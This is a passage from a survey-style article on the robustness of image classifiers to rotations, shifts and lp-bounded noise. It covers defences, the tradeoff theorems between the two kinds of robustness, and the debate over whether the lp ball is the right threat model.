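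In practice, training data is limited, and the attack can move a picture outside its group. It turns each test picture by up to 30° from its current angle, so a house number that already leans by 30° can end up at 60°. Yang and colleagues treat the attack range as a larger set that covers each group, which makes their test harder than the theorem requires.

Their results on house numbers nevertheless agree with it. These photographs vary in tilt, and worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised natural accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13% and grid accuracy from 18.85% to 92.71%. On CIFAR-10, the same training lowered natural accuracy from 92.11% to 90.41%. Training without the penalty on both the original pictures and the hardest copies instead raised natural accuracy to 93.44%, but the classifier was less robust, with a grid accuracy of 68.14%.

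### Networks with built-in invariance

Another approach is to design the network so that rotations matter less. In a rotation-equivariant network, the feature maps turn with the picture, and later layers can then discard the orientation. Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test one such design, which applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and in mirror image.

With standard training, the network with built-in rotational symmetry had a grid accuracy of only 16.85%, compared with 9.52% for an ordinary network. Its symmetry covers turns of 90°, while the attack uses turns of up to 30°. Adding random rotations to the training raised its grid accuracy to 71.64%, compared with 58.29% for an ordinary network with the same augmentation. The symmetric network's natural accuracy stayed high, at 93.08%. However, an ordinary network trained on random rotations with the penalty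 had about the same grid accuracy, at 73.50%.

A spatial transformer instead estimates how a picture has been turned or shifted and straightens it before classification. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network to make this estimate. When they corrected the attacked picture by transforming it a second time, grid accuracy was at most 45%. When they went back to the original picture and applied only the part of the attack that the estimate had missed, grid accuracy was 83% to 84%. The estimates were therefore good, and most of the loss in accuracy came from transforming the picture twice, which leaves larger empty areas. A deployed system has only the attacked picture, so the lower figure is the realistic one.

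*Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to vision transformers. Its module estimates rotation, scale and other changes separately and keeps each within set limits, because an unrestricted module can learn to squash the picture into a line. It reuses the classifier's early layers, which saves computation. The module raised a fixed classifier's accuracy on rotated handwritten digits from 52.95% to 96.10%, but lowered it by about 2% on upright digits.

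That classifier was not trained on rotated digits, so the gain looks larger than it would against a stronger baseline. On photographs of European moths with random changes of angle, size and shear, a standard network scored 90.2%, one trained with augmentation 95.1%, and the better version of the new module 96.5%. Augmentation alone provided most of the improvement. All these figures are averages over transformed pictures, and a grid search for the worst transformations could give much lower ones.

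Some older networks are sensitive to shifts partly because their last layers attach a separate weight to each position in the picture. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues replaced these layers in VGG-16 with an average over all positions. On ImageNet pictures shifted by up to 50 pixels, the average relative loss in performance fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Some sensitivity remained because earlier layers summarize the picture in fixed blocks of pixels. A shift regroups the pixels and changes these summaries unless it moves the picture by a whole number of blocks.

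### Choosing a crop that moves with the picture

Shifman and Weiss avoid this problem with a method that works on any trained classifier and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their program scores every crop of a fixed size within the picture and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop. If the camera moves by one pixel, the winning crop is usually still in the picture, one pixel further along, with the same score. The network then receives exactly the same input as before.

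The method only needs the same crop to score highest when the image shifts, so the score does not have to locate the object. One version multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds the results and takes the remainder after division. The method can fail if the shift moves the highest-scoring crop out of the frame or brings in one with a higher score at the edge.

For a picture n pixels wide and high and a crop of k by k pixels, there are n − k + 1 possible crop positions along each side. Shifts of up to Δ pixels in any direction bring the total to n − k + 1 + 2Δ, of which n − k + 1 − 2Δ are available after every shift. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that no shift can change the answer is at least

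$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The experiments use n = 224 and k = 140, so the bound is (83/87)², or 91.0%, for shifts of one pixel and 42.3% for shifts of nine pixels. A smaller crop strengthens the guarantee but gives the network less of the picture.

Measured stability was better than the bound because a good classifier often gives the same label even when the crop changes. With the random score, the share of pictures on which a one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's label fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, and for shifts of up to nine pixels it fell from 15.8% to 10.1%. Accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%.

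The bound is an average over pictures, so it does not certify any particular one, and it covers only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct. It also applies only to shifts by whole pixels. A rotation recalculates nearly every pixel by interpolation, so it leaves no crop unchanged.

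## Whether the ℓp ball is too narrow a definition of attack

Engstrom and colleagues argue that training against pixel noise, the standard defence, does not also protect against rotations and shifts, and that research on adversarial examples needs a broader notion of similarity than pixel-by-pixel distance. They accept the reason for using the ℓp ball, which is that two images very close in an ℓp norm look alike to a person. But images that look alike can also be far apart in every ℓp norm, so a network that resists every change inside the ball may still fail on a change outside it that a person would ignore. If such failures are common, accuracy inside the ball does not measure robustness in general.

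Images that look similar can be far apart in ℓp distance. If a white vertical line, 1 pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels go from white to black and another 20 from black to white. Each of these pixels changes by 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. Both exceed the usual budgets for MNIST, which are 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ2.

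Enlarging the ball to include the shift would not work. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

### Networks trained against pixel noise

Engstrom and colleagues tested the argument on networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, grid accuracy was 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.02%, compared with 2.80% for the standard network.

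The MNIST network's extra weakness came from shifts. Its accuracy under shifts alone was 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard network, while accuracy under rotations alone was about the same for both. Tramèr and Boneh examined the first layer of an MNIST network trained in this way and found that it mostly applies thresholds to pixel brightness, at about 0.3 and 0.7. Thresholding removes faint noise from a black-and-white digit very effectively, but it does not undo a shift.

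The small gain on CIFAR-10 is not good evidence of protection. The ℓ∞-trained network did slightly worse than the standard one under shifts alone and rotations alone, and its natural accuracy was 12 points lower.

In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained a series of networks against increasingly strong PGD noise on three datasets. As resistance to noise rose, resistance to rotations and shifts tended to fall. But resistance rose steadily to another spatial attack, which warps the picture locally by moving pixels small, separate amounts. This ℓ∞ training therefore seems to help with some geometric changes and not others. The evidence on rotations is weaker, because Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for harmful transformations, and gradient searches often miss the worst ones.

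### Noise and rotation together

An attacker can also rotate a picture and then add noise to it. In the 2017 workshop paper, Engstrom and colleagues tested this combination on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. Noise alone lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, random rotations and shifts by about 20, and the two together by 40. They called the combined drop "disproportionately high", since adding the separate effects would give about 22. In the 2019 paper, which covered all three datasets, they described the combined effect as approximately additive.

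The papers do not explain the change. They used different networks, and the comparison is difficult in any case. Once a grid search has reduced accuracy to 1% or 3%, adding noise can lower it by at most that much. Both papers support the weaker conclusion that combining the attacks lowers accuracy more than either attack alone.

### A proof that the two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one classifier can resist both attacks at all. They studied an artificial problem simple enough for a proof. Each "picture" has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 pixels with random values:

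$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y,\ 1/\alpha^2\big), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\ 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

𝒩(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The pixel x₀ is a strong feature, which usually reveals the label by itself. The others are weak features, each only slightly more likely than not to have the same sign as the label. With α = 2 and d = 200, a weak feature has the right sign about 56% of the time. The sum of all 200 has the right sign about 98% of the time, as often as the strong feature does.

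The noise attack may change every pixel by up to 2η, which is 0.28 in this example and enough to move the average of every weak feature from the correct side of zero to the same distance on the wrong side. The attack hardly affects the strong feature, x₀, so a classifier that uses only x₀ has an error of about 8%.

The spatial attack moves pixels around on a grid. Rearranging the weak features doesn't help the attack because they all have the same distribution, so its only useful effect is to move the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that ignores those 49 positions and adds up the features in the rest has an error of about 4%.

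Each defence relies on the pixels that the other attack corrupts, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that no cleverer classifier can avoid the conflict. For any classifier f, with error R∞ under noise and R_RT under rotations and translations,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_\infty(f) + R_{\mathrm{RT}}(f)\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - O\big(1/\sqrt{N}\big).$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the average error approaches the 50% of a coin toss.

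The proof constructs two attacked pictures that have opposite labels but look almost the same. The first is a picture labelled −1 with the noise applied. Its strong feature is still near −1, but its weak features now lean positive. The second starts as a picture labelled +1, whose weak features already lean positive. Among 49 noisy values, some are close to −1 by chance, and the spatial attack can put one of these in the strong feature's place and hide the real strong feature among the others. The two results have almost the same distribution, so a classifier that gets one right will usually get the other wrong. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh calculated that the average error is at least about 42.5%, although a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%.

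The theorem does not show that the same conflict exists for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and suggest only that current networks may rely on superficial patterns with similar properties. Unlike a single pixel, which can disappear among its neighbours, an object in a photograph keeps its shape under both a shift and faint noise, and people still recognize it.

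### Training against both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained real networks against both attacks. They made a noisy copy and a rotated and shifted copy of each training picture, then trained the network on the copy with the higher loss. The noise limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 4 on the 0-to-255 scale on CIFAR-10. They counted a test picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under each attack separately.

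The jointly trained network scored 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained against noise alone had scored 91.4% and 71.0% under noise, and those trained against rotations and shifts had scored even higher under rotations and shifts. If the two goals did not conflict, a single network could have matched the noise-trained networks' scores. Resisting both attacks therefore lowered accuracy by five to eight points, much less than in the artificial problem.

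Part of this shortfall may come from the training method. On CIFAR-10, the joint network classified all of its altered training pictures correctly and fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the network memorized examples because it had not learned features that resist both attacks.

They then blended the attacks, giving each a share of its full strength. A half-and-half blend on MNIST, for example, allows rotations of 15°, shifts of 1.5 pixels and noise of 0.15. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Blending two kinds of ℓp noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 3 points. This agrees with another of their theorems, that for linear classifiers a blend of two ℓp attacks is no stronger than a free choice between them. Under mild conditions, blending noise with a rotation is stronger than a free choice between the two.

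Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition*, object that such a blend limits the attacker without good reason. Adding the full amount of noise to a rotated picture does not visibly change it. They allowed both attacks at full strength and proved that, on a similar artificial problem, no linear classifier can do better than random guessing under this combined attack, though one can be over 99% accurate on unaltered data.

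Their experiments used a stronger noise attack than PGD and a training method that penalizes changes in the network's output. The table gives accuracy when the attacker must choose one attack per picture and when the attacker can apply both to the same picture.

| Trained against | MNIST, one attack | MNIST, both at once | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.48% | 0.01% | 10.55% | 3.52% |
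| Rotations and shifts | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The worse of the two | 91.25% | 44.52% | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Both at once | 88.25% | 58.21% | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| A random mix of noise, rotation and both | 90.33% | 61.74% | 49.17% | 35.33% |

On CIFAR-10, training on the worse of the two attacks gave little protection against their combination. Training on a random mix more than doubled accuracy against the combination and lowered accuracy against single attacks by less than one point. The true worst-case accuracies are probably lower, since the search chose the worst rotation and shift before adding noise, which can miss more harmful pairs.

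### Changes inside the ball that alter the true label

The ball can also be too wide. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to a digit that make a person see a different digit. A network that keeps its original answer after such a change is wrong, although the usual test counts it as robust.

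For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of another class, trying small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It then altered the digit to resemble that image as closely as the ℓ∞ limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

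Even a provably robust network can mislabel images changed in this way. One network came with a proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of those made by hand. The proof is valid, but the original label it guarantees is wrong when the digit itself has changed. Networks trained to resist more noise also matched the human labels less often on these images.

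The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore excludes a one-pixel shift but includes some changes that turn one digit into another. No other choice of ε solves both problems. Tramèr and colleagues show that a better distance is also hard to find. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Constructing such a distance is thus as hard as solving the classification problem.

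The experiments cover only MNIST, because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. At the smaller limits common for photographs, changes that alter an image's correct label are less of a concern. Training with rotations and shifts as well as noise brought the MNIST networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large amounts of noise still did worse than an undefended network.

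### The case for keeping the ball

The ℓp ball is still useful because its exact definition lets researchers compare defences under identical rules and check the results by program, without human judgement. Its supporters also regard it as a minimum test, since a classifier that fails under imperceptible noise is not robust in any useful sense. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines attacks by an ℓp ball and treats even the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, as a minimum test. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also defines adversarial examples with a norm ball, but describes it as a threat model and not a complete theory of what looks similar.

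A robustness standard based only on rotations and translations would also be too narrow, like one based only on noise. In experiments by Tramèr and Boneh and by Rowe and colleagues, networks trained only against rotations and translations had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues instead present combining pixel distances with rotations and translations as a next step towards the right notion of similarity.

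### What real attackers do

In a more radical criticism, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found more than fifty papers on defences that used essentially the same rules: an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. They could not find a real system whose attackers would have to make the changed picture indistinguishable from the original.

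Their examples have looser limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping or footage of a television screen. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. This criticism also applies to the spatial attack's limits of 30° and 10%, since few real attackers would need to stop there. Still, rotations and shifts are closer than faint noise to what the pirate does.

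An attacker could even submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, as ℓ∞ training often does, make this easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that standard test sets do not represent the conditions in which a classifier will work. He also defended small-norm research as basic science.

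*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Madry, Tsipras and others to testing defences, lists the worst-case performance of learning algorithms as a reason to study adversarial robustness, separate from security. The case for spatial robustness rests partly on this reason.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, ℓp attacks were intended as a toy problem in the 2014 paper that popularized them, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems, but this largely has not happened. *Position* (2025), a position paper on certified defences, observes that defences typically work against one specific attack but not others.

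Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, judge that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They call robustness in the ℓp ball a necessary but not sufficient condition, and say it made methods comparable. Much of the field has since moved to language models, where attackers may write any text and researchers must judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues consider these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They recommend that scientific work return to narrow, formal problems like those the ℓp ball provided, but accept that less formal demonstrations are valuable where a real system is at risk.
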